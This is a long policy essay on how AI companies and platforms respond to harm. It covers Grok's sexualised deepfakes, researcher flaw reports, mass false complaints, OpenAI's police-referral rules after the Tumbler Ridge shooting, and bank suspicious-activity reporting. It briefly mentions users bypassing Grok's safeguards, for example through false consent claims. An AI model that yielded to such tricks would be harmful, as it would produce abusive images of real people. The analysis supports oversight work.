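Around 9 January, Grok announced that only paying subscribers could use the image tool. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Muvija M (2026) reported in *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* that xAI restricted image editing for all users late on 14 January. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the next morning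 people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear.

The official investigations have moved far more slowly. The European Commission announced its investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and the ICO opened another on 3 February. Ofcom's researchers tested Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert (2026). On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and the handling of complaints about it. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision nine months after opening the investigation. The Commission's case was still open in early December.

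xAI restricted the tool nine days after Ofcom first contacted X, before any regulator had reached a finding. Bad publicity, the two national blocks and the threat of fines all came within those nine days, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The restriction was also incomplete. The News International, citing Reuters, describes tests in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users told it that the people shown had not consented.

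X had enough evidence to act. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports under the DSA never mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, or about 28 million for each member of a three-person team.

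Some users did face consequences. Masnick (2026) writes on the news site Techdirt that police arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them to the national tip line. In July 2026, xAI sued one user. But changing the tool mattered more, because anyone could use it in seconds, and removing pictures and punishing users one at a time could not keep up.

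An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect at the start of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when the Commission has not yet enforced the ones it already had. Her argument is strongest for images shared on X. For images that a chatbot makes in private, Ofcom's account suggests that the law did have a gap, at least in the UK.

### When researchers report a flaw

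A victim usually reports one picture, but the underlying fault may be that the model will make a fake nude image of anyone whose photo it is given. Outside researchers often find such faults first. They can write to the company's security team, use its form for reporting harmful content, apply for a bug bounty (a payment for finding a flaw), or publish what they found.

None of these routes guarantees an answer. The DSA's right to a reply covers particular pieces of illegal content, and the Take It Down Act covers particular images. Neither covers a method for tricking a model into making thousands of such images, so a researcher who reports one depends on the company's own policy. CCDH had a similar problem in its test when it used a content form to report a pattern in how ChatGPT answers a child. OpenAI's one reply did not address that pattern.

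*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI companies lag far behind the software industry in handling these reports. It proposes a standard form to help companies reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency quickly. It also calls on companies to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and to promise not to sue or punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Without that promise, researchers who test a model's safeguards may lose their accounts.

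Their third proposal is a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others. Researchers would not have to write to a dozen companies, some of which may never reply. The system would also create a list of working attacks, which its operators would have to keep secret until the companies had blocked them.

### False and mass complaints

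Companies have a reasonable objection to answering every report quickly, because many reports are worthless or malicious. In the second half of 2025, the firm Enforcity sent 838 unusable reports to Automattic, which owns WordPress.com. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes them as AI-generated copyright notices about material that was not on its sites. Automattic suspects that such firms are paid for each report they submit, valid or not.

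Strict deadlines make false complaints more likely to succeed. If a platform sees a 1% chance that the FTC will fine it $53,088 for ignoring a valid request, ignoring one costs it about $531 on average. If wrongly deleting a harmless picture costs it $1, then by the earlier formula it saves money by deleting any picture when the complaint has more than a 1 in 532 chance (about 0.2%) of being valid. The platform would therefore delete nearly everything that anyone complains about. It would not pay for a $5 review first, because a wrong deletion costs only $1. The Take It Down Act adds to this incentive by protecting platforms from lawsuits over removals they make in good faith.

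A rule that removes any post after, say, 50 complaints would let 50 organised users get any post removed. Companies can avoid this by treating multiple complaints about the same post as one case and judging the post itself rather than the number of complaints.

The DSA contains two other safeguards. Platforms give priority to "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national authority has approved for their expertise, and they can stop processing notices from people who keep sending unfounded ones. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process. These measures work best against repeat senders such as Enforcity. A deepfake victim is usually reporting abuse for the first time, so a company that relied on senders' track records would review her report last.

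Companies can also check different claims in different ways. Software can confirm in seconds that a link leads nowhere, which would resolve most reports like Enforcity's, but it cannot confirm that a woman did not consent to a picture. For intimate images, a company could instead hide the picture at once and let the person who posted it appeal. A wrongful removal would then last for days, whereas strangers may keep copies of a real victim's picture for years. This approach would be much harder to defend for a news article or a political post, because a few days offline may be all the complainant wants.

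## When an AI company tells the police about a user

A ban cuts a user off from one service, but it cannot stop someone who is armed and planning an attack. Reviewers can only read what the user typed, so finding out whether the danger is real usually takes a police officer, a relative or a doctor. In June 2025, OpenAI considered telling the police about a 17-year-old user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but decided not to. Eight months later, she killed eight people.

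### The Tumbler Ridge case

About two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account but did not refer her, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

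The Wall Street Journal reported that the chats had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police. O'Leary did not mention a debate. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended contacting the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* describes a complaint alleging that two such recommendations were rejected. No court has tested these allegations.

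If the province is right, the reviewers recognised the danger, but their managers lost the argument for telling the police. If OpenAI is right, the reviewers applied a rule that was too narrow. Either way, the detector had flagged the account and people had read the chats, so a more sensitive detector would not have changed the decision in June.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then drove to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five children before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

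OpenAI found her second ChatGPT account only after the authorities published her name. O'Leary wrote that the company already had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it had missed her. OpenAI reported the second account to the police and promised to improve the system.

In April, Altman apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted law enforcement. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

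### What other people knew

Police had already gone to the family's home several times over Van Rootselaar's mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and she had been in hospital under the province's Mental Health Act. In the two years before the attack, police also seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. A relative told The Globe and Mail that police returned the guns about a month before the shooting.

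It is unclear whether she used one of those guns at the school. In February, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town, said it had never seized the main weapon. A court filing in November claimed that the RCMP had seized it and given it back. In late September, the RCMP's commissioner was still withholding details of the guns because the investigation was active (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it’s still too soon to release details*).

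At least one other person allegedly knew what she was planning. In October, US prosecutors charged James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state, with conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country. They say he gave her money and helped her plan. He has not been convicted. *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) describes messages that the two allegedly exchanged on Discord, a chat service. In August 2025, she wrote that she wanted to kill more people than the gunman at Montreal's École Polytechnique had in 1989, and that a mall would be the best place.

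| Who | What they had before the attack | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chats about gun violence, June 2025 | Banned the account |
| RCMP | Mental health calls, guns in the home | Visited, seized guns, returned them |
| Discord | Messages about a mass shooting, from August 2025 | Reported them shortly after the attack |
| Bryant (alleged) | Her plans | Told no authority |

There is no sign that anyone at Discord read the messages in time, so Discord's failure may have been one of detection.

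A referral in June 2025 would have reached a police force that had been to the house only a few months earlier. It might have prompted another visit or given officers a reason to oppose returning the guns. This is the best argument that a referral would have mattered, but it depends on which guns she used and how officers would have responded to a report of violent chats that contained no plan. The police had stronger information than OpenAI's when they seized the guns, and the guns were still returned.

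### What the chats contained

Much of the evidence about the chats is becoming public through lawsuits in California. Families sued in April, and by September there were 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the newest suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

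OpenAI asked the court to keep the chats sealed, citing the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a US law on stored messages. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. She noted that the RCMP had never asked for secrecy.

One amended complaint, from the husband of the educational assistant who died, alleges that Van Rootselaar repeatedly had ChatGPT write stories in which she was the killer. In one she shoots a child in the head, and in another she attacks a mall, according to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026). A reviewer who read only these stories would have had to decide whether they were fiction or rehearsal. That decision would have been much easier for someone who could also see the Discord messages about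 malls.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's defence that ChatGPT turned down the user's requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. In autumn 2025, after a series of cautious replies, she wrote that she disliked the newer version and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

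These figures suggest that ChatGPT often behaved as OpenAI intended, but they do not support the company's case on detection. If a user triggers 1,800 refusals, each one is a sign that something may be wrong. A refusal blocks only one answer, and nobody will notice how many there have been unless the company counts them across a user's accounts.

### How OpenAI changed its rule

The old threshold depended heavily on the word "imminent". The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had known its date could have concluded that it was not imminent. A strict reading excludes people who are slowly working towards an attack, even though an early warning gives police and doctors more time to help them.

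OpenAI has since loosened the rule and can now refer a user to the police even if the user has not revealed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new rule, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

The new rule still requires an "imminent and credible" risk. OpenAI says this account would qualify, so it must now interpret "imminent" more broadly or give more weight to signs other than a stated plan. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI has not published the structured criteria its investigators use.

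O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the attack. But new criteria help with old cases only if somebody reopens them, and she did not mention a review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence. Such a review need not take many people. If there were 5,000 of these accounts, reading each for 12 minutes would take 1,000 hours, or about six people's work for a month. If OpenAI had done this in late 2025, it might have referred the attacker to the police before the attack.

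The company also promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, which the ministers had requested, and periodically reassess how sensitive its automated systems are. It also promised to direct distressed users to services in their own country.

Some warnings now go to families instead of the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her, so a rule like this could have applied if she and her mother had linked their accounts. A parent can lock up a gun or call a doctor, and needs less evidence than the police before acting. But a parent may also punish a child who has done nothing wrong, or be the person the child is afraid of.

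Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose personal data when it judges this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. The policy does not specify how likely or imminent the danger must be.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals under the new rule between July and September 2026, or about two a day. It has announced no other figures for the rule. If ChatGPT has 500 million users, that is about one referral for every 2.5 million users.

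Rijo also notes that OpenAI did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody can tell whether the looser rule has increased referrals. OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, or how many concerned a threat to a specific person. The total could come from 250 investigations, which would mean OpenAI refers nearly everything it investigates, or from 20,000, which would mean it refers 1%.

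OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". The most informative addition would be a follow-up of every referral, counting how many people the police contacted, how many they found to be dangerous, and how many turned out to be harmless. OpenAI may not have these numbers, because police forces do not always tell a company what became of its referral.

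OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. One involved the Florida analyst who threatened his former girlfriend and received probation. The other involved a farmer, aged 36, from Espírito Santo in Brazil. He allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would attack the police and kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Rijo takes these details from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC.

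The farmer spent 54 days in custody before a judge released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because police who see only the user's messages cannot tell whether the user typed a threat on its own or as part of a story that ChatGPT was helping to write.

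OpenAI's example also falls outside the quarter it was used to support. If the man spent 54 consecutive days in custody until 13 August, police arrested him around 20 June, so the referral must have come before July. The 200 referrals and the example therefore don't show how often a referral leads to an arrest.

### Reasons for restraint

Far more people talk about violence than commit it. They write thrillers, vent about a boss, or describe a nightmare. Future attackers are so rare that even a very accurate test for them would mostly flag people who will never attack anyone (see the base-rate arithmetic at the start).

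Some of the people most likely to be wrongly identified as dangerous have a mental illness. Many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts about stabbing a partner or dropping a baby. The thoughts horrify them, and clinicians do not regard them as a sign that the person will act. They may find it easier to describe these thoughts to a chatbot than to a doctor, and the written description can look like a confession.

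A police visit can do serious damage. The Washington Post recorded fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 to 2024 and found signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people killed. Most visits end peacefully, but the person may still lose a job, custody of a child or the trust of neighbours. Someone could also abuse the referral process by getting into a colleague's account, or opening one in the colleague's name, and typing threats to send the police to them.

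Reporting may also stop people from asking for help. There is little direct evidence about chatbots, but the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied a similar effect on Wikipedia. Visits to articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. The comparison is imperfect, because confiding in a chatbot is different from reading an encyclopedia and a company that reports 200 people a quarter is different from a government surveillance agency. But users who are thinking of hurting someone have more to fear than curious readers did. Without that fear, some of them would have told ChatGPT, which would have advised them to see a doctor.

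Those users might also move to a model that nobody monitors. Van Rootselaar said she would switch to another AI because ChatGPT had become more cautious. A user who expects a visit from the police has a stronger reason to switch, and the most determined users are probably the most likely to leave.

The loss of privacy matters even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. In the United States, police usually need a judge to approve a warrant before they can read someone's private messages. When a company searches its own service and volunteers what it finds, no judge is involved. The user may also live under a government that treats protest as violence. OpenAI's information about the Brazilian farmer reached his government through the FBI, and a company that sends information to other governments this way has little control over how they use it.

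### Reasons to report sooner

People who study attacks have long distinguished between making a threat and posing one. The US Secret Service and the Department of Education examined 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000. In about four fifths of them, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their target. A company that waits for an explicit threat against a named person would miss most attackers like these.

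An FBI study published in 2018 covered 63 people who carried out shootings between 2000 and 2013. More than half had revealed their intention to someone. Of those whose planning the researchers could date, about three quarters had planned for at least a week. This supports OpenAI's decision to stop requiring a target, means and timing, since investigators often have days or weeks to learn them.

Both studies looked only at people who attacked. They show that attackers often give warning, but they can't show how many people give the same warning and never attack. The FBI study also contains a caution for anyone who thinks that a report is enough. In 41% of its cases, someone had told law enforcement about the shooter's worrying behaviour, and the attack still happened. (Attacks that police prevented after a report were outside the study, so this does not mean that reports fail 41% of the time.)

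The benefit of a lower threshold depends on how many of the additional people referred would otherwise attack someone. Suppose that 2% of the 200 people OpenAI refers in a quarter would do so, or four people. If it referred 2,000 people instead, the share might fall to 0.5%, or ten people. At best, the additional 1,800 referrals would prevent six attacks, or one for every 300 referrals. Many people would consider that too many referrals if each one means armed officers at the door, but most would probably accept it if each means a phone call and a conversation with a nurse.

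Threat-assessment teams aim for the milder response. They bring together police, teachers and mental health staff, who share what they know before anyone decides what to do. In an early trial in Virginia schools, teams using the psychologist Dewey Cornell's guidelines handled 188 threats and quickly resolved about 70% of them as passing outbursts. The rest got a fuller assessment. However, school teams can draw on adults who know the student, while an AI company may have only a user's email address.

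The police can also check facts that the company cannot see. Continuing the example, suppose that having had guns seized from their home is 20 times as common among future attackers as among the other people reported to the police. For someone among the additional 1,800 with such a record, the chance of an attack rises from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 16. For the rest of the 1,800, it falls slightly. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had the chats and the RCMP had the record of the guns, so neither could make this calculation.

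This supports sharing information more than it supports arresting more people. It would justify a low threshold for asking police whether they know of other danger signs, but a high threshold for sending officers to the house. Such a system would still expose private chats to the police, so it would need strict limits on how long they keep reports that lead to no further action.

### What therapists' experience suggests

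Therapists have faced the same conflict for half a century. In 1969, a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but officers questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

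In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many other US states adopted some version of the rule. The case involved a failure to follow up on a report, although people usually cite it as an argument for reporting. The psychologist reported his patient, Poddar, to the police, but they released him and nobody took any further step.

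There is little evidence on whether such duties save lives, and some of it suggests that they lead to more deaths. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they introduced a mandatory duty to warn, and estimated in 2014 that the laws raised homicides by 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided violent patients. Only a small share of killers are in therapy, so a 5% rise in all homicides seems too large for the laws alone to have caused. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that a duty to report makes people safer.

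A therapist also knows more than a reviewer at an AI company. Therapists meet their patients, can ask what they meant, and can change the treatment or arrange a hospital stay instead of calling the police. A reviewer sees text from a stranger and so has reason to be less certain about any one user. But the company can read months of conversation word for word and compare one user with millions of others.

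### What the law requires

OpenAI denies that it had any duty to report Van Rootselaar. In September, it filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In an unredacted version of its argument, made public on 7 December, OpenAI contends that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company makes a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned.

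US law generally does not require people to protect a stranger from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the offender. In *Tarasoff*, the court found such a relationship between a therapist and a patient. The California judge would have to decide whether a chatbot company and its user have a comparable one. The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack. Because that claim is about what ChatGPT did rather than what the company failed to report, they could win on it even if they lose on the duty to warn.

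The US Stored Communications Act, a federal law, allows but does not require a communications provider to give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, OpenAI is freer to disclose chats. Providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material, but that duty does not extend to threats of murder. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to direct suicidal users to crisis services and does not mention calling the police about violence.

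Canada's federal privacy law also permits disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The organisation must tell the person whose information it disclosed in writing without delay, which could alert a dangerous user before the police arrive. Other provisions let a company report a suspected crime to the authorities. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that even a lawyer's confidential information may be disclosed to prevent a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. None of these rules by itself requires an AI company to report a user.

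The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it suspects that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. The Commission's decision to class ChatGPT as a very large search engine does not settle this, since the Act treats search engines and hosting services separately. Germany can also prosecute a person who credibly learns of a planned murder and fails to report it in time, which might apply to an individual reviewer working there.

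If a court ruled against OpenAI, an AI company could owe millions for an attack it failed to report, while a mistaken referral would usually cost it little. The formula for blocking accounts implies that the company would then refer users on much weaker evidence, and the police would have to sort through the referrals. Lawmakers could limit this by defining what companies must report and by making them responsible for careless referrals as well as missed ones.

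## What becomes of banks' reports of suspicious transactions

American banks must tell the government about customers they suspect of crime. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to report a suspicious customer, but not for reporting somebody innocent. AI companies would face a similar rule if courts made them pay for every attack they failed to report.

Banks have little reason of their own to stop *money laundering*, which is moving money to hide its criminal origin or to pay for a crime. Card fraud often costs a bank money, but a drug dealer's deposits earn it fees just as other customers' deposits do.

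### Two kinds of report

About 335,000 banks, casinos, money-transfer firms and other businesses send reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The two main kinds of report work very differently.

The business files a *currency transaction report* whenever a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything seems suspicious. The total can come from several smaller transactions. Many of these reports describe routine deposits, such as a supermarket's takings.

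A bank must file a *suspicious activity report* when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction is criminal, generally if at least $5,000 is involved. For example, a customer who deposits $9,500 in cash three days in a row may be trying to avoid a currency report. Splitting deposits for that purpose is called *structuring* and is itself a crime. The bank's process resembles an AI company's because software flags the deposits and an analyst judges whether to report them.

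FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency reports. By an old FinCEN estimate, a suspicious activity report takes between half an hour and three hours to complete. At that rate, writing the 2025 suspicious activity reports would have taken 1,200 to 7,200 people a year, and reading them at 12 minutes each would take about 480 people a year.

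464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search the reports through FinCEN's portal. A few large agencies, including the FBI and the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), also search copies on their own systems.

### How many reports anyone opens

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million currency transaction reports filed from 2014 through 2023. They had accessed fewer than 1% of the reports more than twice.

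The 5.4% excludes searches in the agencies' own systems, where 96% of all searches took place in 2025. GAO could combine the two sources only for 2023. That year, agencies accessed about 4 million reports, less than 3% of the ten years' total. The combined share for the full decade is unknown because most internal systems did not have access records covering all ten years.

Access is also a rough measure of use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or find what they need in a page of search results without opening a report. But even if the share of currency reports used were three times the share accessed, agencies would have left more than four fifths of them unused.

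The system looks much more useful by other measures. Agencies ran over 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025. The IRS's criminal investigators searched the reports in 94% of their cases, and 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one report about the main suspect. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency report.

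### Leads and archives

These figures are consistent because reports have two uses. A report can be a *lead* that starts a case, which requires somebody to read it while there is still time to act. It can also be part of a *searchable archive*, where an investigator who already has a suspect's name can look for bank accounts, business partners or unexplained cash. An archived report may therefore become useful years later, even if most never do.

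About 89% of IRS criminal investigations concerned someone who appeared in the archive, but only about 10% began with a suspicious activity report and 1% with a currency report. According to GAO, an average of about 35 IRS cases a year began with a currency report between 2020 and 2022. Businesses filed an average of about 17 million currency reports a year from 2014 through 2023, so roughly one in half a million led to an IRS case.

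Investigators can draw heavily on the archive in large cases. They reviewed 16,172 reports, or about 437 per case, in the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards in 2025. These were standout cases, but they illustrate how a report that means little alone can help when investigators combine it with hundreds of others.

The 88.6% still overstates what the archive contributes, because a report about a suspect may have contained nothing new to investigators. Reports about people who handle cash are also common. The currency reports filed in 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers. Measuring the archive's value would require comparing similar cases with and without access to it, and none of these agencies has published such a comparison.

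In GAO's survey of law enforcement agencies, an estimated 91% considered currency reports important to their work. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency reports in 1972 and has never raised it. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, high enough to eliminate at least 90% of the reports. But the IRS (2026) defends the current threshold, noting that nearly half of its investigations involved a main suspect with a currency report under $20,000. That shows which reports investigators would lose under a higher threshold, but not how many cases would have failed without them.

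Some of the best leads come from criminals who split up their deposits to stay under the reporting threshold, which banks then notice. Businesses recorded more than 900,000 instances a year of this practice, known as structuring, in their suspicious activity reports from 2019 to 2023. Counting how many reports are opened does not capture this effect of the threshold.

### How fines can make reports less useful

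In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts showed mathematically how a government can get less information by punishing banks more severely for missed reports. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf appeared.

The model makes five assumptions:

- A report tells the government only that the bank found a transaction suspicious, and cannot pass on everything the bank knows.
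- The government fines banks for missing a launderer, but never for reporting an honest customer.
- The bank is always uncertain, so any transaction could turn out to be laundering.
- The bank has to monitor all its transactions before it can report the suspicious ones.
- Nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew, so the government cannot judge whether its decision was reasonable at the time.

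Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. For $1 per transfer, it can run a check that gives the right answer 90% of the time. The check marks 90 of the laundering transfers as suspicious, along with 990 honest ones. It misses the other ten laundering transfers, which are among the 8,920 it does not mark. Each report costs the bank $50. Investigators uncover a tenth of the laundering that the bank does not report, and fine the bank for each case.

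The bank can skip the check and pay the fines, report the 1,080 suspicious transfers, or report everything. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, with the cheapest in bold.

| Fine per missed case | No checks | Report suspicious transfers | Report all transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | **$50,000** | $69,000 | $510,000 |
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | **$164,000** | $510,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $1,064,000 | **$510,000** |

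If the fine for failing to report laundering is small, the bank does not check transfers. If the fine is moderate, the bank checks them and reports those that seem suspicious. Once the fine exceeds $446,000, the bank also reports transfers that look harmless, because even a 1 in 892 chance of laundering then has an expected cost above the $50 cost of a report.

Suppose investigators have time to examine 500 transfers. If the bank reports only the suspicious ones, investigators who pick 500 of those reports at random will find about 42 cases of laundering. If it reports all 10,000 transfers, they will find about five, the same as if they had picked transfers at random without any reports. Investigators therefore catch no more launderers under the highest fine than with no fine, and the bank wastes its $510,000.

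Takáts concluded, contrary to what most lawmakers would expect, that the fine for failing to report a crime should be lower when the crime does more harm. The government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, so it is more likely to catch a bank that misses a case. If investigators in the example uncovered half of the unreported laundering instead of a tenth, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine exceeded $89,200.

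Takáts's more practical suggestion was to charge banks for each report. With the $1 million fine, a $63 fee would again make it cheaper for the bank to report only the suspicious transfers. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, since the fee is meant to make each bank think before it files. He also suggested a period without fines for banks that report well.

The model treats reports as leads. Thousands of unnecessary reports will make the important ones hard to find for someone who has to read them all, but will be much less of a problem for someone searching for a name. Real suspicious activity reports also include a written account and the amounts involved, which investigators can use to decide what to read first. The complete loss of information in the last row is therefore an extreme case.

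### Whether banks really cry wolf

Takáts compared his model with American data up to 2004. FinCEN's fines for neglecting suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained of *defensive filing*, saying that institutions increasingly filed reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

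FinCEN's complaint is better evidence than the national trends, because prosecutions can fall for many reasons, including a change in prosecutors' priorities after the September 2001 attacks. Takáts himself called the evidence "scattered".

Banks still behave defensively in at least one way. They can apply to exempt some low-risk customers from currency reports, but large and regional banks told GAO they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and creates more legal risk than continuing to file. This matches the model on a small scale, since nobody punishes a bank for filing an unnecessary report.

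Italian banks send suspicious transaction reports to a financial intelligence unit, which analyses them and passes on those it believes involve laundering. From 2009, the rules told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk, partly to reduce useless reports. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied the period from 2009 to 2012. They concluded that banks probably reported more legitimate transactions and missed fewer ones that involved laundering, which they interpreted as banks giving up accuracy for deterrence.

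*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used a more direct method, drawing on confidential data on individual banks' reports before and after inspections to separate the effect of an inspection from other changes. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then took some action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

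This study is stronger evidence on whether pressure makes banks' reports worse than the one by dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, who had to infer the missed cases from a theoretical model. It is compatible with Takáts, who also expected moderate pressure to improve reporting. Italian banks may have been in the middle row of the table and American banks closer to the bottom.

### Banks rarely learn which reports helped

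A bank could file fewer useless reports if it knew which ones had been useful. Most agencies can't tell banks this because they don't keep track. GAO estimated that only 13% of law enforcement agencies record any information about their use of currency reports. Of the 23 agencies that described how they record it, just two recorded anything about the outcome.

It is hard to trace what banks' reports achieve. An investigator who searches a name may find a currency report, two suspicious activity reports and a tax record, and cannot easily say which one solved the case. Officials from four agencies told GAO that they leave currency reports out of court records and warrants, in some cases to avoid revealing how they investigate. Congress has required the Justice Department to publish an annual account of what the banks' reports achieve, but the second one included no outcomes for currency reports.

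FinCEN relies partly on a satisfaction survey. In 2025, 91% of the roughly 1,400 users who responded said that the information was valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN cautions that the response rate was low, and GAO found earlier surveys of this kind unreliable. Even from a perfect survey, a bank would learn only that investigators like the database, not whether its own reports on, say, used-car dealers were worth writing.

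Without that information, a bank has to judge its detectors by what its own analysts decide to report. Software trained on those decisions will reproduce any habit of defensive filing, just as alert-screening software reproduces analysts' mistakes.

Tracking is possible when a case has a clear outcome. FinCEN runs a separate programme that tries to recover money stolen through online fraud, and in fiscal year 2025 it handled 392 referrals. Victims had reported losses of $362.6 million. FinCEN's partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million. Each referral concerns specific stolen money, so FinCEN can count how much is recovered.

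The IRS began a programme in March 2025 to give financial institutions feedback on their suspicious activity reports. In all 94 federal court districts, it also runs or belongs to teams that go through the reports and assign leads. If the reports were spread evenly, each team would receive about 200 every working day. The IRS credits the teams with $385.4 million in seized assets over three years, but does not say how many reports they read.

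### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

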